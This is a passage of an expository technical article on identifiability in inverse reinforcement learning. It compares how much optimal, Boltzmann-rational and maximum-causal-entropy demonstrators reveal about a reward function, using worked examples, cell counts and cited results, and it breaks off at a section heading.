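# How much demonstrations reveal about a reward function: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators compared

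## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and three models of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that accounts for the behaviour of an agent, called the demonstrator. The reward function represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each thing that can happen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the problem is to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

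Engineers use the method when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example, since car makers can learn from the way their customers already drive. For that purpose the learned reward only has to produce good imitation. Biologists have also applied the method to animal behaviour, and it could in principle uncover what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an imitator can do well with a reward that is not the demonstrator's own, but understanding the demonstrator requires the true reward or something close to it.

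Inferring rewards is difficult because many reward functions usually produce the same behaviour. A woman who walks to work may enjoy walking, dislike the bus or want to save the fare, and watching her for another month will not show which. How many explanations the observer can rule out depends on what they assume about the link between reward and behaviour. If they assume she always chooses the best option, her walking shows only that she prefers it to the bus. An observer who assumes she sometimes chooses the worse option, but less often the worse it is, can also learn from the mornings she takes the bus.

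### States, policies and action values

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition rule τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s,a,s') attaches a number to every such step. A discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The return of a path through the states is the discounted sum of its rewards:

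G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ² R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The value V^π(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes a in s and then follows π.

Two more quantities do most of the work in what follows. The expected reward r(s,a) is the average of R(s,a,s') over the next states that action a can lead to from s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

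Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a' of Q*(s',a') ],

where E averages over the next state s'. The equation defines Q* in terms of itself, but it has exactly one solution. Put any two guesses for Q* into the right-hand side, and the largest gap between them shrinks by a factor of γ or more, so repeated substitution drives all guesses towards the same function. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) available in s. The advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and its size is what the agent loses by taking a once and then playing perfectly.

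### Three assumptions about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an unknown reward function from the policy it produced. The observer sees the policy and knows the transition rule and the discount factor. A demonstrator model is a rule that assigns a policy to every reward function, so inferring the reward means inverting that rule. Letting the observer see the whole policy is an idealisation, since real data consist of finitely many steps, but it isolates the ambiguity that no amount of further data would remove.

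Most algorithms in the literature, according to Skalse and Abate, rest on one of these models:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions that maximise Q*(s,a).
- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)).
- A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, or soft-optimal demonstrator, maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, and takes a with probability proportional to exp(β Qsoft(s,a)), where Qsoft is an action value that includes the bonus from later steps.

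The number β > 0 is the inverse temperature. When β is near zero, the demonstrator chooses almost uniformly at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the action with the highest value. The softmax rule turns a list of values into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Both noisy demonstrators use this rule and differ only in the values they apply it to.

Here the observer knows β. Otherwise, the observer also couldn't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves both noisy policies unchanged. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) covers the same three models but allows any positive β, so its sets of candidate rewards are larger.

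The optimal demonstrator was the first of the three models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy and identified it as a key issue. To address it, they picked a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This makes the answer unique, but the added precision comes from the selection rule, not the demonstrations.

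Optimality also does not determine a single policy for each reward, because when actions tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal. A common fix is to have the demonstrator give every optimal action positive probability, which makes its policy "maximally supportive", and to set the exact probabilities by convention, for instance by splitting ties evenly. Skalse and Abate also require an optimal policy to choose optimal actions in every state, including states it never visits. A policy that only maximises return from the starting state could choose badly in unvisited states without lowering that return.

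*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator into the field. It combines prior knowledge with the evidence of the demonstrator's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. This requires a probability for each action under each candidate reward. Strict optimality is a poor choice here because it gives every mistake probability zero, so a single mistake would permanently rule out the true reward. A softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so an action that is poor under a candidate reward counts as evidence against that reward without ruling it out, and the poorer the action, the stronger the evidence.

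Ziebart (2010), in the doctoral thesis *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the soft-optimal demonstrator from a statistical problem. An observer has measured some averages of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as how much time a driver spends on motorways, and must choose one of the many policies that reproduce those averages to use for prediction. They chose the most random one, as measured by causal entropy, which is the sum of the uncertainties of the successive actions, each judged only on what the agent knows when it acts. They proved that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, among policies that fit the measurements. The weights that enforce the fit behave like a reward function,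 and the resulting policy is the softmax in the list above.

Read as a description of an agent, the same mathematics gives a demonstrator that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + (1/β) H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in a state, zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The soft action value then obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

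Qsoft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qsoft(s',a')) ],

with the sum running over the actions a' available in the next state. The only change from the equation for Q* is a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum: it always exceeds the true maximum, by at most (1/β) log m when there are m actions, and the excess is greatest when the actions are equally good. As Ziebart and colleagues noted, putting the maximum back gives the standard procedure for computing optimal policies. Their own notation can mislead a modern reader, since they write "softmax" for the log-sum-exp.

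Their original model covers a fixed number of steps without discounting. Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy along with the reward, which keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. They also explain why the model uses causal entropy. The ordinary entropy of whole trajectories includes the environment's randomness, so an agent that maximised it would favour actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain, even though those actions may be risky. Causal entropy counts only the agent's randomness, and the two entropies are equal when the environment is deterministic.

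Ziebart and colleagues tested the noisy model in a small experiment in their 2010 paper. They simulated a helicopter and produced five flawed hovering flights of 100 time steps each by adding noise to a good controller's choices. They then used two methods to infer a cost function, the negative of a reward, from the flights. One method assumed that the demonstrations were close to optimal, and the controller built from its cost function performed badly, because no cost function made any optimal flight match the flawed ones. The controller built from the maximum-causal-entropy cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. This doesn't show that the method identified the true cost function, because a different one can also produce good flights.

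### Sorting reward functions into cells

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a demonstrator model as a function f from reward functions to policies. The invariance partition of f groups reward functions into cells, where two rewards R₁ and R₂ share a cell exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, a learner can find the cell that contains the true reward, but the data cannot distinguish between the rewards in it. The larger the cells, the less the demonstrator's behaviour reveals about its reward function.

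The definition applies to anything that can be computed from a reward function. Consider a single choice between tea and coffee, with three candidate rewards. Under R₁ tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, under R₂ tea is worth 5 and coffee 4, and under R₃ tea is worth 5 and coffee 1. An observer who learns only which drink is better cannot separate the candidates, because tea is better under all three. The difference between the two rewards is 4 under R₃ and 1 under R₁ and R₂, so an observer who learns it can separate R₃ from the other two. The partition by difference therefore refines the partition by preferred drink, splitting its single cell in two.

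Skalse and colleagues turn this into an order. They call f "no more ambiguous than" g when every pair of rewards that agree under f also agree under g:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

If the reverse fails, f is strictly less ambiguous, and observing f gives strictly more information about the reward. In the example, the difference in reward is strictly less ambiguous than the preferred drink. Some sources cannot be ranked this way. Knowing only the worth of tea separates R₁ from R₂ and R₃ but does not separate those two from each other, so it is neither more nor less ambiguous than knowing the difference. An observer with both facts can tell all three apart, and Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

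If we can compute g(R) from f(R) without knowing R, then f is no more ambiguous than g. This rule lets us compare demonstrators without detailed calculation. In each state, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's most probable actions are those with the highest Q*, so its policy determines which actions are optimal. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is therefore no more ambiguous than optimal behaviour.

The order can show that one source has finer cells than another, but not how much finer. To measure this, Skalse and Abate add a distance between reward functions and measure the diameter of each cell, which is the greatest distance between two of its members. A complete description of a cell requires a list of the changes one can make to a reward without leaving the cell. Two such changes recur under all three demonstrator models.

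### Two changes that leave behaviour alone

The simpler change is successor-state redistribution, which alters R(s,a,s') across the next states s' while keeping the expected reward r(s,a) the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −1 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. The Bellman equations for Q* and Qsoft contain the reward only through r(s,a), so no action value changes and all three demonstrators behave as before. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value because they do not affect r(s,a).

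Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. If the state with reward 3 became nine times as likely as the state with reward −1, the average would rise to 2.6, while the constant reward would still average 1. For a fixed environment, though, one could avoid the issue by writing rewards as functions of state and action only, so that they cannot vary with the next state.

Potential shaping is subtler. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and replace the reward by

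R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the change as a training aid. Engineers often add rewards for partial progress to help a learning system along, and badly chosen ones can teach it the wrong behaviour. Shaping by a potential cannot, because of a cancellation. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms contribute

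[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Action values shift in the same way, from Q*(s,a) to Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Because the amount subtracted does not depend on a, the ranking of actions in a state and every advantage stay the same. A softmax over these values is also unchanged, because subtracting one number from all the values in a state multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which normalising removes. Skalse and colleagues showed that the soft action values also shift by −Φ(s), so shaping does not change the behaviour of any of the three demonstrators.

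Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make some previously optimal policy suboptimal. But an observer who knows the environment has made such an assumption, and in a particular environment many further changes can leave the optimal actions unchanged.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping. If Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in all states, then γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = c, and every return rises by c/(1 − γ). This requires γ < 1 and a constant that applies forever. Skalse and colleagues model the end of a task as a terminal state that the agent never leaves, where all rewards are zero and Φ must be zero too. Under that convention, adding a constant only to the steps before the end need not be shaping. It can also change behaviour, because a bonus for each step gives an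 agent that could finish early a reason to delay.

With 10 states, 4 actions and no terminal state, the two changes reduce the 400 numbers in a reward function R(s,a,s') to 30 independent quantities. Redistribution leaves only the 40 expected rewards r(s,a) relevant to behaviour, and shaping removes another 10 because it has one free number per state. The remaining 30 amount to three per state, one fewer than the number of actions.

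Economists found the same kind of ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions. These models are closely related to the soft-optimal demonstrator. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that behaviour in such a model leaves a potential for each state undetermined.

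### The two-branch example

The demonstrators behave differently even in a small decision problem. An agent starts in state S and takes two steps. Action a leads to state X and action b leads to state Y, and neither gives an immediate reward. At X or Y the agent chooses once more, collects the reward below, and enters an absorbing state where all rewards are zero.

| State | Choice | Reward | Next state |
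| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | a | 0 | X |
| S | b | 0 | Y |
| X | either action | 0 | absorbing state |
| Y | better action | 0.5 | absorbing state |
| Y | worse action | −2 | absorbing state |

The discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the inverse temperature is β = 1. Transitions are deterministic, so the expected reward of each action is the reward in the table, and redistribution can alter only the rewards of impossible transitions. Every path has the same length, so adding a constant c to the rewards at S, X and Y is ordinary shaping, with Φ(S) = −1.9c, Φ(X) = Φ(Y) = −c and zero in the absorbing state. Both actions at S have zero reward, so any preference between a and b there must come from how the demonstrator values its own next choice. The best and worst rewards in the problem are both available at Y.

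Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any fixed environment, a maximally supportive optimal policy determines the reward up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies determine it more precisely, up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The two noisy models therefore divide reward functions into the same classes, but an observer who interprets the same policy under each model will generally infer two different classes.

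## What optimal behaviour leaves undetermined

When an optimal demonstrator takes one action and never another, an observer can learn that the chosen action is better, but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the coefficients of its cost function. For a finite decision process, one can describe exactly which rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour.

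### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the first such description, for rewards R(s) that depend only on the current state. Suppose the demonstrator takes the same action, action 1, in every state. This loses no generality, because one can number the actions differently in each state. Let Pₐ be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes action a in s, and treat R as a column with one entry per state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

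(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state,

where I is the identity matrix.

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition from Bellman optimality. The value of the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. If the policy is optimal, switching to another action for one step cannot increase the value, so R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV. The reward R does not depend on the action, so it cancels, leaving P₁V ≥ PₐV. The expected value of the next state must therefore be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other.

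An agent lives in two rooms and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The demonstrator always chooses the right-hand room. The value of this policy is R(right)/(1 − γ) in the right-hand room and R(left) + γR(right)/(1 − γ) in the left-hand room. The difference is R(right) − R(left), so the policy is optimal exactly when R(right) ≥ R(left). The reward functions that satisfy this condition fill half of the plane with coordinates R(left) and R(right).

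Rewards on the line R(right) = R(left) also satisfy the optimality condition P₁V ≥ PₐV, and they would do so for any other policy. If every state has reward c, then every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), so the two sides of the condition are equal for every action a. A constant reward, including zero, therefore makes every policy optimal.

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, whether or not the constant is zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each inequality as a vector that must not point away from R, and sort problems by how these vectors lie around the origin. One of their categories, for problems in which no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal, is empty because any nonzero constant does so. Some policies, however, are optimal only under constant rewards. Suppose the demonstrator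 in the two rooms always stays where it is. Its choice in the left-hand room requires V(left) ≥ V(right), and its choice in the right-hand room requires the reverse. The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the two rewards. The agent may dislike moving, but a reward that depends only on the room cannot express that.

This demonstrator differs from the one that always goes right only in what it does in the left-hand room. Changing that choice shrinks the set of possible rewards from half a plane to a line. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) describes the same instability in large environments built from a fixed list of features, where changing the demonstrator's action in one state can reduce a continuum of possible rewards to a single one.

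The two rooms also show how much the inferred reward can depend on the selection rule. In Komanduru and Honorio's restatement, Ng and Russell's rule adds up the demonstrator's margin over the best alternative in each state, subtracts λ times the total size of the rewards, and caps the size of each reward at Rmax. For the demonstrator that always goes right, the rule gives R(right) = Rmax and R(left) = −Rmax whenever λ is below 2. For the same behaviour, it gives zero in both rooms when λ is above 2.

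### Which optimal policy does the demonstrator show?

Rewards that depend on the action can explain more. With an expected reward r(s,a) for each action, every policy is optimal for at least one reward function that is not constant, which gives 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for all others. Replacing the 1s with positive rewards that vary between states can fail, although Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive rewards would work. In the two-branch example, suppose the demonstrator goes to X, and the rewards for its chosen actions are 1 at S, 1 at X and 10 at Y. Going to X earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while going to Y earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the demonstrator's choice at S is not optimal.

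*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines the "feasible reward set" as all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. Under this definition, the demonstrator may follow any optimal policy, so an action it never takes could still be optimal.

On that reading, a reward with ties belongs to several feasible sets, so the sets overlap and do not form an invariance partition. Grouping any two rewards that could produce the same policy does not give a partition either. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee could choose tea, like someone who strictly prefers tea, or coffee, like someone who strictly prefers coffee. Both strict preferences would then share a cell with indifference but not with each other, since they never lead to the same choice, and this is impossible in a partition.

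A maximally supportive optimal policy uses every optimal action, so an observer can infer that any action it never takes is worse. A constant reward function makes every action optimal, so it can then explain only a demonstrator that uses every action in every state. Skalse and colleagues also require the action probabilities to depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, a demonstrator could encode its entire reward function in the digits of the probabilities it uses to choose among equally good actions.

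Real demonstrators may well ignore some of their optimal actions. For example, a habitual walker might never take an equally good bus, and an observer who assumes maximal support would wrongly conclude that the bus is worse. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this mistake does little harm if the aim is to compute a good policy, because any action that is optimal under the inferred reward is also optimal under the true one. It matters more if the aim is to learn the walker's preferences.

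Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, but this does not carry over to the other demonstrator models. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises the common use of constant rewards to argue that inverse reinforcement learning is hopelessly ambiguous, because they do not explain arbitrary behaviour in maximum-entropy models. If every state offers the same number of actions, a soft-optimal demonstrator with a constant reward chooses uniformly at random, so any other policy rules out a constant reward.

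### Every reward that keeps the same actions optimal

Skalse and colleagues use the name "optimality-preserving transformation" for any change of reward that keeps the same actions optimal. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation when there is a function Ψ, assigning one number to each state, for which

r₂(s,a) + γ E[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

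The proof that this inequality captures exactly these changes relies on Ψ being V₂*, the optimal value function of R₂. Suppose a suitable Ψ exists. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so equality holds for at least one action in every state, and Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over actions. This is the Bellman equation for optimal values under R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ = V₂*. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁.

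For the other direction, suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, and set Ψ = V₂*. Under R₂, an action in state s is worth at most V₂*(s), and it is worth exactly that much only if it is optimal. The inequality therefore holds, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. The inequality also describes what a maximally supportive policy leaves undetermined, because the policy determines the set of optimal actions and, given the demonstrator's tie-breaking convention, that set determines the policy.

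Rearranging the inequality gives a recipe for writing down every reward in the cell:

r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s')] − ζ(s,a).

A reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal can be built from any value function Ψ and a penalty ζ(s,a) for each action, which is zero if the action is optimal and any positive number if it is not. Successor-state redistribution can then vary the reward across possible next states without changing its expected value. The terms in Ψ are potential shaping of a zero reward, with potential −Ψ, and the penalty is the advantage with its sign reversed. The observed policy reveals which penalties are zero but not how large the others are.

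Metelli and colleagues derived the same formula for feasible sets, in the form

r = −B̄ζ + (E − γP)V, with ζ ≥ 0.

Here B̄ replaces the penalty with zero for every action the demonstrator takes, E copies a state's value to all its actions, and P averages over next states. Unlike the recipe above, this formula lets an action the demonstrator doesn't take have a zero penalty, so it allows unused optimal actions and readmits the constant rewards. If every unused action must have a positive penalty, the formula describes exactly one cell. Metelli and colleagues write that positive penalties make the observed policy the only optimal one, which is true only if the policy takes a single action in each state. If it mixes several, other mixtures of the same actions are optimal too.

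Optimal behaviour doesn't determine the order of the individual rewards, and changing the rewards while preserving their order can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose one path gives a reward of 3 immediately and another gives 2 now and 2 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the second path is better, with a return of 3.8 against 3. Cubing every reward keeps their order, but the first path is now better, with a return of 27 against 15.2. Optimal behaviour depends on sums of discounted rewards, and the order of those sums can change even when the order of the individual rewards doesn't.

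### Counting and measuring the cells

A maximally supportive policy reveals one set of optimal actions for each state. The set cannot be empty, so with |A| actions there are 2^|A| − 1 possibilities in each state, and with |S| states there are

(2^|A| − 1)^|S|

combinations. Each combination describes a cell that contains at least one reward, since the recipe produces one if we set Ψ to zero and every penalty for a non-optimal action to 1. Three states and two actions give 3³ = 27 cells. An absorbing state with zero rewards adds nothing to the count, because all its actions tie by definition.

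The recipe also gives the size of each cell. Consider the space of expected rewards r(s,a), which has |S||A| dimensions. If k(s) is the number of optimal actions in state s, the cell has dimension

|S| + Σ (|A| − k(s)),

where the sum runs over states. The first term counts the free values of Ψ, and the sum counts the free penalties. Different choices of Ψ and ζ always produce different rewards, because a reward function has only one optimal value function and one set of advantages.

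For three states and two actions, the 27 cells divide up as follows.

| States in which the two actions tie | Number of cells | Dimension of each cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The eight cells without ties fill the six-dimensional space except for their boundaries, so a reward drawn at random from a smooth distribution almost certainly falls into one of them. Under either noisy model, there are instead infinitely many cells, each with three dimensions, one for each state's potential.

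The difference grows with the size of the problem. The process with 10 states and 4 actions from the previous section has 15¹⁰ cells, about 577 billion, of which only 4¹⁰, about a million, have no ties. A randomly drawn reward falls into one of these cells without ties, so the optimal policy gives at most 20 bits of information about it. All 40 expected rewards can still vary independently, whereas a noisy policy leaves only 10 dimensions free.

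Any reward function in a cell of full dimension can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the cell. Let δ be the smallest value gap between an optimal action and a worse one. Changing every expected reward by less than δ(1 − γ)/2 moves every action value by less than δ/2, which is too little to make a worse action optimal. At γ = 0.9, changes smaller than 5 per cent of δ therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged. Much larger changes can also preserve the policy if they are in the right directions, since the recipe puts no upper limit on the penalties.

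If a demonstrator uses one action in each of three states and may be ignoring other optimal actions, the set of optimal actions in each state is either the observed action alone or both actions. The feasible set then contains 2³ = 8 of the 27 cells. One has full dimension, and the other seven lie on its boundary, including the cell where everything ties. The two readings of optimality therefore agree for a typical reward, but an algorithm that doesn't guard against boundary solutions can return a reward of zero.

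Limiting rewards to states, as Ng and Russell did, removes some cells but doesn't make the remaining ones small. The two-room problem has two states and two actions, so rewards on actions would give nine cells. Rewards on rooms alone give three, in which the right-hand room is better than, worse than or equal to the left-hand one. The first two each cover half the plane.

When an optimal demonstrator uses two actions in the same state, their values must be equal, and this equation reduces the cell's dimension by one. An avoided action gives only an inequality. Exact ties are harder to establish than inequalities from finite data. Komanduru and Honorio noted that when a learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, the slightest error can break a tie. They therefore restrict their method to problems where some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its alternatives by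 a fixed margin. For n states and k actions, the number of samples they require grows roughly as n² log(nk) divided by the square of that margin, so it becomes unbounded as the margin approaches zero.

### Three explanations of the same choices

In the two-branch example, the agent can get at most 0 at X and 0.5 at Y, so discounting gives Q*(S,a) = 0 and Q*(S,b) = 0.45. An optimal demonstrator that starts at S goes to Y and takes the better action there. If it starts at X, it uses both actions, because they tie. Its cell has dimension 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 5 in a six-dimensional space, because the tie at X removes one dimension.

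The table compares the original reward with two others from the same cell.

| Expected reward or value gap | Original | Payment for the trip | Escape from X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a at S (leads to X) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b at S (leads to Y) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| either action at X | 0 | 10 | −1,000 |
| better action at Y | 0.5 | −5 | −1 |
| worse action at Y | −2 | −5.01 | −2 |
| value gap at S | 0.45 | 86.5 | 899.1 |
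| value gap at Y | 2.5 | 0.01 | 1 |

Under the original reward, the agent goes to Y for a small prize and has to act carefully there. Under the second reward, Y is unpleasant and X is pleasant, but the agent receives 100 for travelling to Y, and what it does on arrival hardly matters. Under the third reward, the agent gains nothing at Y and goes there only because X is terrible.

The recipe generates all three rewards. (Ψ(S), Ψ(X), Ψ(Y)) is (0.45, 0, 0.5) for the original reward, (95.5, 10, −5) for the second, and (−0.9, −1,000, −1) for the third. The penalties are the value gaps in the last two rows of the table. For instance, the second reward for action a at S is 95.5 − 0.9 × 10 − 86.5 = 0, as in the table.

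An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under all three reward functions, even if the observer can start it at S, X and Y as often as they like. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent likes Y, whether it dislikes X, or how bad a mistake at Y would be. Metelli and colleagues point out that watching a demonstrator take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how bad the others are. For the same reason, the observer cannot determine how suboptimal policies rank against each other.

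### Seeing trajectories instead of the whole policy

Recorded behaviour usually reveals less than this, because the observer sees choices only in the states the demonstrator visits. A noiseless optimal demonstrator may avoid large parts of its environment. If it always starts at S in the two-branch example, every run goes to Y and ends there, so no record, however long, contains a choice made at X.

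The record is then compatible with three cells, since either action alone or both could be optimal at X. In the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, a demonstrator that visited three states would leave the set of optimal actions unknown at the other seven, so 15⁷ cells, about 171 million, would fit the same record.

Skalse and colleagues proved that trajectories from a maximally supportive optimal policy determine the reward up to a looser optimality-preserving transformation. The inequality for Ψ must still hold everywhere, but the actions that reach equality have to match the demonstrator's only in the states the demonstrator visits. In other states, any non-empty set of actions may be optimal. The proof is the same as before, applied to the visited states.

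Rewards in unvisited states are still constrained, because staying away from those states must be optimal. If all the other rewards in the two-branch example keep their original values, each action at X can have any reward below 0.5. At 0.5 the trip to X would tie with the trip to Y, and above 0.5 it would be better. Lowering the reward for the trip itself raises this limit. X could be worth 1,000 if action a at S had a reward below −899.55, since the discounted value of arriving at X would be 900 and the trip to Y is worth 0.45. The demonstrator's absence from X therefore shows only that going there, including the reward for the trip, is worth less than going to Y.

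Short records can also hide ties between optimal actions, even in states the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator uses two optimal actions in a state and the observer has seen only one, the estimated feasible set is too large, because it requires only that the unseen action be no better than the seen one, when the two are equally good. If the transition probabilities are known, the set still contains every feasible reward. Metelli and colleagues found that identifying one of the demonstrator's actions in each state is enough to guarantee this, but that excluding the wrong rewards requires identifying every action it uses.

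An observer who must also learn the transition rule from the same data can determine even less about the reward, because they may not know where the untried actions lead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes earlier work that handled this situation by replacing the feasible set with two learnable sets, a smaller one that contains only feasible rewards and a larger one that contains all of them. These are the tightest such bounds the data can support. A reward inside the smaller set certainly fits the demonstrator, a reward outside the larger set certainly doesn't, and the data are not enough to classify the rewards in between.

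An observer can learn almost as much about the reward from the trajectories of Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators as from their full policies. These demonstrators give every action a positive probability, so a large enough set of runs includes every state the agent can reach from its starting states. Skalse and colleagues proved that trajectories add ambiguity only about the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach. In the two-branch example with β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes to X with probability 1/(1 + e^0.45), or in about 39 per cent of runs, so the observer sees what it does there.

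## How the frequency of worse choices reveals value gaps

Suppose an observer knows that the demonstrator in the two-branch example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and sees it go to X in about 39 per cent of runs. The observer can work backwards from this frequency to the value gap of 0.45 that produced it. The calculation is the same in every state. Both noisy demonstrators choose with probabilities proportional to exp(β q(s,a)), where q stands for Q* or Qsoft. The normalising factor is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when we divide the probability of a by the probability of b. Taking natural logarithms leaves

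log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β (q(s,a) − q(s,b)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b, which the observer can calculate from the policy. Dividing it by β gives the value gap.

For example, a demonstrator might take the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time in one state and 60 per cent of the time in another. The log-odds are log(90/10) ≈ 2.20 and log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. At β = 1, these are also the value gaps. At β = 2, both gaps are half as large, but the first is still 5.4 times the second.

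The identity distinguishes the three reward functions that produce the same optimal behaviour in the two-branch example. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at Y takes the better action 92 per cent of the time under the original reward, where the gap is 2.5. Under the reward that makes X terrible, the gap is 1 and the frequency is 73 per cent. Under the reward function that rewards the trip, the gap is 0.01 and the demonstrator takes each action almost equally often.

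A state with m actions yields m − 1 independent gaps. The earlier process had 4 actions, so it yields three gaps per state, which matches the number of quantities per state that shaping and redistribution left. Turning the gaps back into rewards takes another step, which differs between the two noisy models.

### Order and size

A ranking of actions from best to worst is ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes how far apart the actions are in value. An error-free demonstrator gives only ordinal information, and only part of the ranking, because it never takes an inferior action and so doesn't show how the inferior actions compare with each other.

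*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to n, and the second gives nothing. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows this probability exactly can work out θ. If θ has 64 equally likely values, that is six bits of information. Telling large values of θ apart from observed choices takes a great many observations, because the probabilities are so close. At β = 1 they are 73 per cent for θ = 1 and 88 per cent for θ = 2, but 99.988 per cent for θ = 9 and 99.995 per cent for θ = 10.

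The size of a value gap matters whenever a decision trades one thing against another. Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which two language models answer the same three questions. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, which is worth 100, and model B has slightly better style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method can always pick the best model if its data show only which of two responses is better.

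### Errors that ignore the gap

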